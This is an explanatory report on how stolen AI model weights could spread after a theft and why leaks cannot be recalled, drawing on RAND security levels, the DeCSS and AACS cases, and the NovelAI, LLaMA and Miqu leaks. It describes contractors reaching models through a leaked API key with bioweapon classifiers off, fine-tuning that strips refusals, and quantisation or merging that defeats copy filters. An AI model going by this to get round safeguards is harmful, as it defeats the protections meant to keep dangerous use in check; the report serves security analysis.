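# How stolen AI model weights could spread after a first theft, and whether the loss can be undone

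## What does a thief hold once model weights are stolen, and how could they spread further?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has many billions of them, and together they determine how it responds to any text. They are stored as a file or a set of files. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep these files on servers they control and let customers use the models over the internet without giving them the weights. A first theft occurs when weights leave the developer without permission. It creates a new holder, meaning any person, group or state with a working copy, who may then lose the copy, give it away, sell it or publish it. Secondary proliferation is any such spread from the first thief to others.

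Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights. The software cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines those lists with the weights, layer by layer. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. None of these steps requires the developer, and the weights don't change while the model runs, so a copy on someone else's hardware answers as well as the original.

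RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights. It named only two things that a thief needs besides the file: computing power for inference, which means running a trained model, and the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it and an engineer could leave with it memorised. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

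Stealing weights is attractive because the thief can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024 it put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under seven dollars for a million words of output. But the thief does not get the training data, code or staff needed to produce a successor. The stolen copy therefore remains roughly as capable as it was on the day of the theft unless its holder can improve it, and models that anyone may download can catch up with it in time.

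### Which controls disappear

Most of the safeguards on a commercial model are outside the weights, on the developer's servers. The developer can close the accounts of customers who misuse the model, keep and search records of conversations, and run classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests or answers. A thief who copies the weights has no reason to rebuild these safeguards.

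An error at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows that the filters are separate from the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors test and rate its models. A single software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious traffic to reviewers. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the otherwise unchanged models.

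Anthropic could still review past use because it had the raw transcripts. It ran another of its models over everything people had typed in the period, and that model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The developer has no transcripts from a copy on a thief's server, so nobody could carry out such a review.

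Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent. These refusals are built into the weights, so a stolen copy will at first refuse too, but its holder can train it further. Researchers have repeatedly shown on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, that a modest number of examples in which the model complies is often enough to remove the refusals. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse to offer such training or can inspect the examples, but it can't control training on a thief's machine.

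### Lost access and lost weights

In April 2026 Anthropic temporarily lost control of who could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, though the model itself was not stolen. Anthropic billed it as better than competing systems at finding flaws in software, and had released it to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of users in a private chat on Discord, a messaging platform, reached the model on the day it was publicly announced, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. The Decoder adds that they combined this member's credentials with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up, and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's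 source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed an investigation into access through an outside vendor's systems, and said Anthropic had found no compromise of its own systems. The company's risk report gave the fullest account in August. According to The Next Web's summary of it, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that software uses to call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could reach Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken weights. This is very probably the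 incident that Bloomberg had reported, although the two accounts differ in some details.

Ninety minutes is fast, but it is counted from an outsider's tip, which came after the access had lasted for weeks. When outsiders can only use a model, the developer can still cut them off completely, even after a late discovery. They keep any answers they saved, and someone with enough of those could try distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. If the same flaw had exposed the weights, closing it would have kept out later thieves but had no effect on a copy already taken. The incident is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to reach, since an API key gives use of a model and not the file. It does show that a developer can be slow to notice an intrusion, and a thief needs only one unnoticed transfer to get a copy of the weights.

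### Who could run a copy

The main hardware requirement is memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, and the amount follows from a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Some open-weight models already have about one trillion parameters, which for this purpose are the weights. If the software stores each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight chips of 141 GB each, the capacity of Nvidia's H200, has about 1,130 GB of memory, so the model fits and leaves more than half of the memory free for the intermediate results of each conversation. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 GB and only just fit. At 16 bits, they take up 2,000 GB, and the holder must link two such servers.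 A thief who gets the weights at 16 bits can round them to 4, which is called quantisation, but the model usually loses some quality.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their closed frontier models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to the models most worth stealing. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier weights reach terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), based on an outside estimate for GPT-4. Even a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take 5,000 GB and need five servers instead of one. That is far more than a laptop can handle and out of reach for most hobbyists, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy the servers or rent them from a cloud provider.

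Hardware limits how much a holder can do with a stolen model more than it limits who can use one at all. Each conversation takes up its own memory, and a chip can produce only so many tokens per second, so a company with millions of customers needs a great many servers to run the same model. A team of hackers who want a few sessions at once can manage without them, but a holder who wants tens of thousands of AI agents working around the clock cannot. A state with its own data centres therefore has an advantage over a small group, even when both have the same weights.

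RAND considers the large size of frontier weights an advantage for the defender, because a developer can notice or block terabytes leaving its network more easily than a short document. Size is less of an obstacle to later copying, since a 500 GB file takes a little more than an hour to send over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second and fits on a portable drive.

### How well developers guard the weights

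RAND's study sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker they can be expected to withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 against the standard operations of leading state hacking services, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent. Both figures are rounded expert opinion, not measured success rates.

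RAND also listed measures that developers could put in place within a year. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and using confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. None of these measures was in wide use in May 2024.

Two and a half years later, on 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the claim. The claim has some on-the-record support from Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that they are "not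 even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's August risk report is stronger evidence, because a company has little to gain from falsely admitting that its security is inadequate. The company conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers with advanced methods, and said it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about insiders also fits Rosen's assessment, because SL3 is meant to protect against them.

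Weak protection does not prove that weights were stolen. According to newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* report, the reviews assessed how well the companies could resist an attack and did not find that one had succeeded. The International AI Safety Report, written by experts for governments, recorded no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one frontier model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, but the leaks came from people the developer had given the models to, not from a break-in. No developer appears to have confirmed a theft in the year since. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a state intelligence service would have every reason to keep quiet about a success, and Anthropic learned of the Mythos incident only because someone outside the company reported it.

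Higher levels of security cost money and take time. Rosen mentions cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow work on improving models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require them to. Rosen places more emphasis on what the government could provide, such as classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

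Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, also raised the danger in letters of 30 September 2026, which show concern in Congress but are not evidence of a theft. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank what AI security most needs. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, but the deterrence strategy is not among the recommendations they disclose as directly serving its business. The US National Security Agency gave another reason for worry in the week of the Financial Times report, when it called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement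 with other officials, however, it added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

### Four routes to further holders

If the reported security levels are about right, the likeliest first thief is a state, perhaps with an insider's help, since defences at SL3 should stop most criminals. A state would also have the hardware to use what it took. The weights could move on from there in four ways:

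- Re-theft is theft from someone who had stolen or received the weights, as when one state's hackers break into the servers of another state's intelligence service.
- Onward transfer is a state's deliberate handing of the weights, or of use of the model, to an ally or to a proxy such as a hacking group that works on its behalf.
- A sale passes a copy to one or more buyers for money, and the seller may be a criminal, a corrupt insider or a state in need of funds.
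- Public dumping is the deliberate publication of the stolen weights, so that anyone can download them.

Only re-theft happens against the holder's will. A state that wanted to keep a stolen model to itself could decline to share, sell or publish it, but would still have to guard it against intelligence services as skilled as its own. With onward transfer, the state could give an ally access without handing over the file, by running the model on its own servers and letting the ally send requests. It could then cut the ally off, much as Anthropic cut off the contractors, whereas an ally with the file could run and copy it without asking.

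Stolen weights can also spread by one of these routes after another. A buyer may resell them, an ally may be careless with them, and the intentions and security of each new holder matter too. Posting the weights publicly spreads them furthest in a single step, although many people who download them will lack the machines to run the model at full size. RAND observes that once a model has become public, securing a particular copy no longer has any value.

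## Why can a leaked digital secret not be recalled?

When the police return a stolen painting to its owner, the thief no longer has it. If they seized a server with stolen weights on it, they would not know how many other copies the thief had made. Each copy is identical to the original, takes little effort to make, and gives off no signal while stored on a disconnected drive. Even a cooperative thief cannot prove that every copy is gone. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the servers of LockBit, a ransomware gang, in February 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had paid the gang to delete it.

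One surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. Suppose a file is on 500 websites and each request to remove it has a 99 per cent chance of success. The chance that all 500 copies disappear is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. This calculation treats the requests as independent, so it underestimates the chance of success where one large host can delete thousands of copies at once. It also ignores copies on private computers, which make complete removal less likely because requests to websites cannot remove them.

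In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about a program for copying DVDs, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York compared two kinds of epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient does little to stop a disease that people pass to each other. The court thought that a program that defeats copy protection spreads in the second way, since everyone who receives it can pass on a perfect copy. It also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because sick people go to a doctor, while people with a forbidden program have no reason to come forward and some have a reason to use it.

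A removal order binds only the people and companies that the secret's owner can find and a court can reach. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, lets a copyright holder demand that a website's host take material down, but a host in another country may be free to ignore the demand. The demand can also make matters worse, because people who see it learn that the file is genuine and that someone wants it removed. GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, posts the takedown notices it receives in a public repository.

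### DeCSS, 1999

Film studios began selling films on DVD in early 1997 and scrambled them with the Content Scramble System (CSS). A player needed a secret key to unscramble a disc, and manufacturers could get a key only by signing a licence with strict security rules. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player and worked out the algorithm and the keys. They used these to write DeCSS, a program that unscrambled a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary file. An expert for the studios needed 20 to 45 minutes to copy *Sleepless in Seattle* with it, and the picture was virtually identical to the original.

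The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) records in detail what happened next. DeCSS appeared online on 6 October 1999, and its source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit, followed about three weeks later. In November the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and hosting companies, and about 25 of the sites came down. The program also disappeared from Johansen's site, but a link to it was back in December. By then the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS, had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries that had shown the program or linked to it. About 93 of them still did.

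DVD CCA sued the operators on 27 December, and the lawsuit set off a campaign to spread the program. Supporters handed out diskettes at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for new ways to distribute it. Many believed they were defending a legitimate use, because DVD CCA had apparently licensed nobody to make a player for Linux, a free operating system popular with programmers. Even before DeCSS, in July 1999, a participant in an online discussion of some earlier code had advised others to download it and spread it as widely as possible before the lawyers could act.

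In January 2000 the trial court in California ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. One of them, Andrew Bunner, appealed, and the Court of Appeal lifted the order four years later, after the case had also gone to the state's Supreme Court. The law protects a trade secret only while it is secret, and the evidence suggested that anyone who wanted DeCSS could already get it before DVD CCA had gone to court. The trial judge had warned that such reasoning would encourage thieves to publish what they stole as quickly and widely as possible. The appeal judges shared this worry but had no remedy for it. They also said that an obscure or short-lived posting does not necessarily destroy a secret, so a court may still help an owner who acts before interested people have found the information.

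The studios did better in New York, where they relied on a part of the DMCA that bans tools for breaking copy protection, whether or not the tools are secret. The main defendant, Eric Corley, published a hacker magazine called *2600*. After a first injunction in January 2000, he removed DeCSS from the magazine's website but kept links to other sites that offered it and urged readers around the world to copy the files. By July the list of links had grown to nearly 500 sites. In August the federal district court barred him from posting the program or linking to it. Corley had argued that this was like locking the barn after the horse had gone, and Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted that the point troubled him. But Kaplan reasoned that an injunction concerns the harm a particular defendant would do, and that if wide distribution were an excuse, defendants would get more people to join in. The court's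 amended final judgment therefore applied to Corley, his company and those acting for them.

The injunction removed DeCSS from one busy website, but the program remained easy to find. VideoLAN, a French non-profit, has for years offered free software that does the same job. The law had more effect on businesses. 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying programs in shops, closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop selling them. Something similar would probably happen with stolen weights. A company with an address and a bank account could not openly sell access to them in a country that enforces the developer's rights, but a court order would have little effect on someone who held a copy privately.

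### The AACS key, 2007

The designers of AACS (Advanced Access Content System), the copy protection for films on Blu-ray and HD DVD, expected keys to leak and made them replaceable. A licensed player combines its own keys with a block of data on each disc to calculate the key that unlocks the film. In February 2007 a member of Doom9, an online forum about video copying, published an intermediate result of this calculation that worked for all discs released until then. The result was a 32-digit hexadecimal number, short enough to fit on a T-shirt.

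In April the organisation that licenses AACS sent takedown notices to Google and to websites that showed the number. On 1 May Digg, a site whose users voted news stories onto its front page, began deleting posts that contained the number and closing the accounts of people who reposted them. Users responded by filling the front page with the number. That evening Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would stop deleting the posts, whatever the consequences. By press counts at the time, a Google search found the number on about 9,400 pages on the afternoon of 1 May and on nearly 300,000 the next morning. Most of the people who posted it that night were probably protesting and had no disc to copy.

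The licensing organisation had a better remedy than the notices, which was to replace the compromised keys. It had announced their withdrawal in April, and discs released from late May carried a new data block on which the published number did not work. Owners of the affected software players had to install an update. The old number still unlocks the discs sold before the change, and hackers had the key for the new discs at about the time these reached the shops. But the organisation could replace the keys again, whereas nobody could have removed the number from hundreds of thousands of web pages.

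### The source code of Claude Code, 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a source map in an update of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude. Companies often compress program code before release, which makes it hard to read, and a source map links the compressed code to the original so that a company's programmers can find errors. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* traces the leak to a list of files to leave out of the package, which did not mention source maps. Anyone who downloaded the update could use the file, which was about 60 megabytes, to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that the leak did not expose any weights. The code was for the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions and lets it use other programs.

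Security researcher Chaofan Shou pointed out the file in a post on X. Within hours, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026), people had copied the code to GitHub, where some of the repositories (project folders) gained tens of thousands of bookmarks and forks. A fork is another user's copy, which GitHub keeps linked to the original.

Anthropic withdrew the update and sent GitHub a takedown notice. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) says that the site disables forks only if the notice explicitly includes them. But it can disable a whole network of more than 100 linked repositories if the copyright holder claims that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. GitHub had done this in response to an Anthropic notice in March 2025, which affected 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). This time the network had more than 8,100.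 PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the takedown affected developers who had only forked Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, including one whose fork contained just examples, documentation and add-ons. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this.

*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, so about 99 per cent of the disabled repositories were outside the corrected request. The case is extreme, but GitHub's notices regularly cover many copies. Jenkins cites 2,661 notices in 2025 that affected 47,288 repositories, or almost 18 each. A central host can remove copies quickly, at the risk of removing much else, but it cannot reach what users have already downloaded.

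The notice also did not stop people from rewriting the program. In the night after the leak, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's rival coding tool, Codex, to rebuild the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that Jin published the result, Claw-Code, before sunrise. Copyright covers a program's text but not its ideas, so a true rewrite may be lawful. Jenkins suspects that this one is too close to the original, but no court had decided the question, and Claw-Code was still online a month later with about 100,000 bookmarks. It is also uncertain how much of the original code has copyright protection, since Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of it and US law requires a human author.

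Rewriting code to get around a takedown used to take a team of programmers weeks or months, but AI has made it much easier. Disguising stolen weights would be easier still. Rounding them from 16 bits to 4 changes almost the whole file, so a filter that looked for exact copies would not recognise the result.

The publicity attracted criminals as well. Within a day, some had put up repositories that promised the leaked code but installed password-stealing malware. Help Net Security reports that one appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. Trend Micro found that the same group had probably been using other popular software as bait since February, so it did not need the leaked code, only public interest in it. Such fakes may put off casual searchers but do little to stop a competent one with a reliable source.

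### Secrets that their owner can make useless

Nobody could recall the AACS key or the source of Claude Code, but only the key lost much of its use. A key or password works only where something such as a disc or server accepts it, and the owner can change what the disc or server accepts. Anthropic could therefore shut out the contractors who had used its models without permission. An exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, likewise stops working where the maker has repaired the flaw, as Microsoft did with the one behind EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. These remedies work only where the change has been made, so old discs still open with the old key, and computers without the update are still vulnerable.

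Replacing a leaked secret can also be possible in theory but too expensive in practice. The studios could have left the compromised player's key off new DVDs, but CSS used short keys of 40 bits, and within weeks of the leak a programmer had published a way to calculate the other players' keys. Only a new system would have helped, but existing players could not have read its discs, and more than five million American households owned a DVD player by the summer of 2000.

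The developer has nothing it can replace to disable stolen model weights, because a copy runs entirely on the holder's own computers. Changing every password, retiring the model, deleting the developer's own copy or training a better model leaves the stolen file unchanged. A patch doesn't help either, because the holder decides what to install.

Before any theft, a developer might try to make the model depend on something a thief would lack. With confidential computing, a thief who took only the encrypted weights, without the key inside the hardware, could not run them. This is a good defence against theft, but changing the key afterwards does not stop a thief who obtained the weights unencrypted. A developer could also train the model to stop working after a certain date or without a secret phrase. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such hidden behaviour can survive some further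 training, so the lock might delay someone holding the stolen weights. But the holder controls the date and text the model receives, can retrain it as often as necessary, and needs to succeed only once. No leading developer appears to have announced such a lock for its strongest models.

The nearest equivalent to a patch is a defence outside the model. If a stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, software makers can look for the same flaws and repair them first. If it could help someone make a poison, suppliers can check more carefully who buys the ingredients. These measures can make a particular misuse harder, but they depend on many organisations that had no part in the leak, and each covers only one kind of harm.

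### Permanent availability and actual use

Leaked files often do less damage than their owners fear. DVD CCA told the California court that the copying DeCSS made possible was "fatal to the DVD video format", yet DVD sales kept growing for several years. Sales might have grown faster without the copying, but the case shows that even when a copying tool is free and impossible to remove, millions of people can go on buying the product because a shop or a rental is more convenient.

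The record for leaked source code is similar. In February 2004 parts of the code of Windows NT and Windows 2000 appeared on file-sharing networks, and within days someone reading it found and published a flaw in an old version of Internet Explorer. In September 2020 a larger leak included the code of Windows XP, and a hobbyist soon built much of the system from it. Copies of both leaks still circulate, but nobody appears to have publicly traced a major attack to either. When the hacking group Lapsus$ published code from Bing and other Microsoft products in March 2022, the company said that it did not rely on secret code for its security. The Claude Code leak looks similar so far. Shrivastava cites the news site Axios, which judged that the leak gave competitors a free lesson in building a coding tool but would not ruin Anthropic's business.

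Some of the damage may be invisible, since an attacker who finds a flaw by reading leaked code is unlikely to say so. But the damage should be limited, because anyone with a copy of Windows can already study the finished program. The source code only makes that easier, and finding a useful flaw in millions of lines still takes skill. Honest competitors also have legal reasons to avoid the leaked code. The published source code of malware has done more harm, because criminals can use it with few changes.

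Weights have more in common with such malware than with the Windows source code, because someone who holds them can use the model as soon as it runs, without understanding the weights. Most source code leaks have been harmless, but this is therefore weak evidence that leaked weights would be harmless too. It is better evidence that people ignore leaked material when a legal product serves them equally well, which could also apply to a stolen model that is hardly better than those anyone can legally download.

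Size also limits use. People usually share very large files through BitTorrent, in which those who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others. If none of the computers sharing a file at the time has a certain piece, newcomers cannot complete the download, even though no court or company has removed anything. Old or unpopular files often become unavailable in this way. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 2,000 GB, which would take almost two days to download at 100 megabits per second. Few people would leave a computer running to share such a file with strangers, particularly if they lacked the hardware to use it themselves.

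When a swarm dies, the file becomes hard for latecomers to get, but people who finished the download still have their copies, and any of them can restart the swarm or pass on a copy by hand. People who have a use for the model and the servers to run it have the most reason to keep a copy after the public has lost interest.

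## What became of the AI models whose weights have already leaked?

Between October 2022 and January 2024, NovelAI, Meta and Mistral each lost control of weights that they had meant to keep private or share only with chosen users. The files reached the public within days, and none of the developers got them back. Published counts of such leaks disagree because the weights got out in different ways.

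### NovelAI, October 2022

The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription website that generates stories and anime-style pictures. Anlatan made its picture model by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, on anime images. The picture service opened on 3 October 2022. Three days later, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), hackers attacked the company's server and released the model and its training code. Anlatan confirmed a break-in. Anyone could now download the files by BitTorrent and make pictures at home for free, while the website charged $10 to $25 a month.

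The model ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, soon wrote instructions for installing it. Anlatan was still trying to remove copies weeks later. An anonymous post on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, reproduces two of Anlatan's complaints to Google, dated 12 November, about programs on Google's servers that distributed the leaked files (*anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*). Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists a complaint from NovelAI ten days later. On 30 November Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the model, along with 23 forks, and said this was the second time it had caught the same user.

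About two years after the leak, *ModelBackup*, by the Hugging Face user SurpassHR, still offered a 4.27 GB file labelled "NovelAI Leak". The label doesn't prove what the file contains, but by then its contents hardly mattered to the company. NovelAI had itself published the old model's weights for research and personal use. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's third-generation model, which was built on SDXL, a larger open-weight successor to Stable Diffusion, so the stolen copy was two generations behind.

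The leak did affect people outside the company. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* treats it as a natural experiment on a Chinese website where customers commission artwork. The leaked model drew only anime, so the paper compares anime commissions with those in other styles. Average prices for anime work fell sharply, while orders and total revenue rose. But NovelAI had opened its paid service only three days before the leak, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of free weights from that of the model's launch.

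### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, a link to a torrent of the files appeared on 4chan. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, the most likely source was someone with early access. ZME Science called it the first public leak of a major company's proprietary generative model, which is right only because Anlatan, whose model had leaked earlier, was a small company.

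One user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's download instructions on GitHub to save Meta bandwidth. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risk of misuse.

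By then people were running LLaMA on laptops. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, software that rounds the weights to 4 bits, which cuts the memory the smallest model needs from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions.

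It is hard to say how much of this activity was due to the leak, because Stanford could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately and a leaked copy is identical to an approved one. The leak mainly opened the model to hobbyists and companies that would not have qualified for access. In July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most businesses to use it, which left little reason to look for the old torrent.

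### Miqu, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, a closed model from the French company Mistral. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. A watermark can help a developer find out whose copy leaked, but can't help retrieve it.

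Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand that the files come down. Other users converted the rounded weights back to 16 bits and then combined Miqu with other models. The conversion does not restore the lost precision, but it makes further training easier. One result, Midnight Miqu, became a favourite for writing fiction. In April 2024, less than three months after the leak, Meta published Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version beat Mistral Medium in Meta's own comparison.

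### Early releases and mistakes

Some weights have leaked shortly before their developer planned to publish them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release in August 2022, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. In July 2024, a torrent of the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, appeared a day before the official release. Such leaks cause harm days earlier but add little to what the release would have caused anyway. The Llama 3.1 leak also shows that volunteers can distribute a file of roughly 800 GB.

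A developer can also release weights by mistake. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2, a language model, and withdrew it within about a day because the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic answers. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft could not claim the copies were unlawful.

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code and accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Neither incident was a leak of weights, though both are easy to mistake for one. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has "theft" in its title, but the accusation is of distillation, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers.

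### Why the published counts differ

RAND counts one irreversible leak, "and arguably two", citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu. Both models leaked through recipients of the weights, not through a break-in. RAND's count is compatible with the International AI Safety Report's finding of no confirmed theft, because RAND asked whether a model had leaked permanently, regardless of who leaked it.

RAND does not explain why it wrote "arguably", but the doubt is very likely about Miqu. One article RAND cites put Miqu's performance near that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but Mensch called Miqu old, and the public got only a copy with rounded weights. LLaMA was more plausibly among the most capable models of its time, although OpenAI released GPT-4 only eleven days after LLaMA leaked.

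Intruders stole the weights of NovelAI's model, and the company confirmed the theft. This contradicts the claim that no theft of weights has ever come to light, unless the claim covers only leading general-purpose models. That is the natural reading, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the International AI Safety Report to systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and NovelAI's model only drew anime. RAND's count similarly leaves out NovelAI because its study concentrates on large language models and similar systems.

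Better server security might have prevented the NovelAI leak from Anlatan, but it would not have stopped the LLaMA or Miqu leaks once outsiders had the files. A developer can avoid leaks like those two by giving early customers access over the internet instead of a copy of the weights. Because leaking files you were given is easier than breaking in to steal them, the number of leaks so far is a poor guide to how often hackers will succeed against a company that shares its weights with nobody.

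### How derivatives carry a model on

A leaked model can outlast the leaked file because people publish altered versions of it. One way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on new examples. The result can be a complete new set of weights, which contains nearly everything the original had learned, or an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original. The complete set would still run if every copy of the original disappeared.

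Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, usually descendants of a common ancestor. In its simplest form it is a weighted average, which the software calculates separately for every parameter:

new weight = *a* × weight in model A + (1 − *a*) × weight in model B

When *a* is 0.5, each parent contributes half. If someone merges the result equally with an unrelated model, and then does so again, the leaked model still makes up an eighth of the final model. A filter for exact copies would miss it, as it would miss a quantised file. Merging needs no training and little computing power, so a hobbyist can do it on a home computer.

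An account called decapoda-research put a converted copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Hugging Face, and Alpaca-LoRA, a widely used program for making adapters, downloaded that copy by default. When the copy disappeared from the site, the program stopped working for new users until they pointed it to one of several duplicates.

It is harder to prove that a model descends from NovelAI's. Many users believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model of late 2022, came partly from the leak, but the claim in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* is anonymous, and others in the same discussion dismissed it as spam. NovelAI trained its model to read the user's text from the second-to-last layer of a component called CLIP, so it tells users to set "CLIP skip" to 2. Many later anime models come with the same advice. This is some evidence that they descend from NovelAI's model, although a developer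 could have copied the method without the weights.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the descendants of any leaked model. The 24 repositories in Anlatan's complaint to GitHub are a minimum for one installer on one site. Open releases give an idea of the possible scale, as Meta said in December 2024 that Hugging Face held more than 85,000 derivatives of its Llama models. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on the site and found long lines of descent, in which licences often became more permissive from parent to child, against the parent's terms. Such studies depend on what uploaders declare, and someone who builds on stolen weights has an extra reason not to name the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes mapping how models descend from one another, partly because most models in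 public collections have so little documentation.

Leaked models probably have far fewer descendants than Llama as a whole, because companies can build products on an open-weight model without worrying about a lawsuit and researchers can publish their work on it. People also lose interest in a leaked model and its descendants once somebody publishes a better model for the same purpose. This took only months for LLaMA and Miqu, but anime models based on Stable Diffusion 1, which NovelAI had also used, stayed popular until good ones based on SDXL arrived around the end of 2023.

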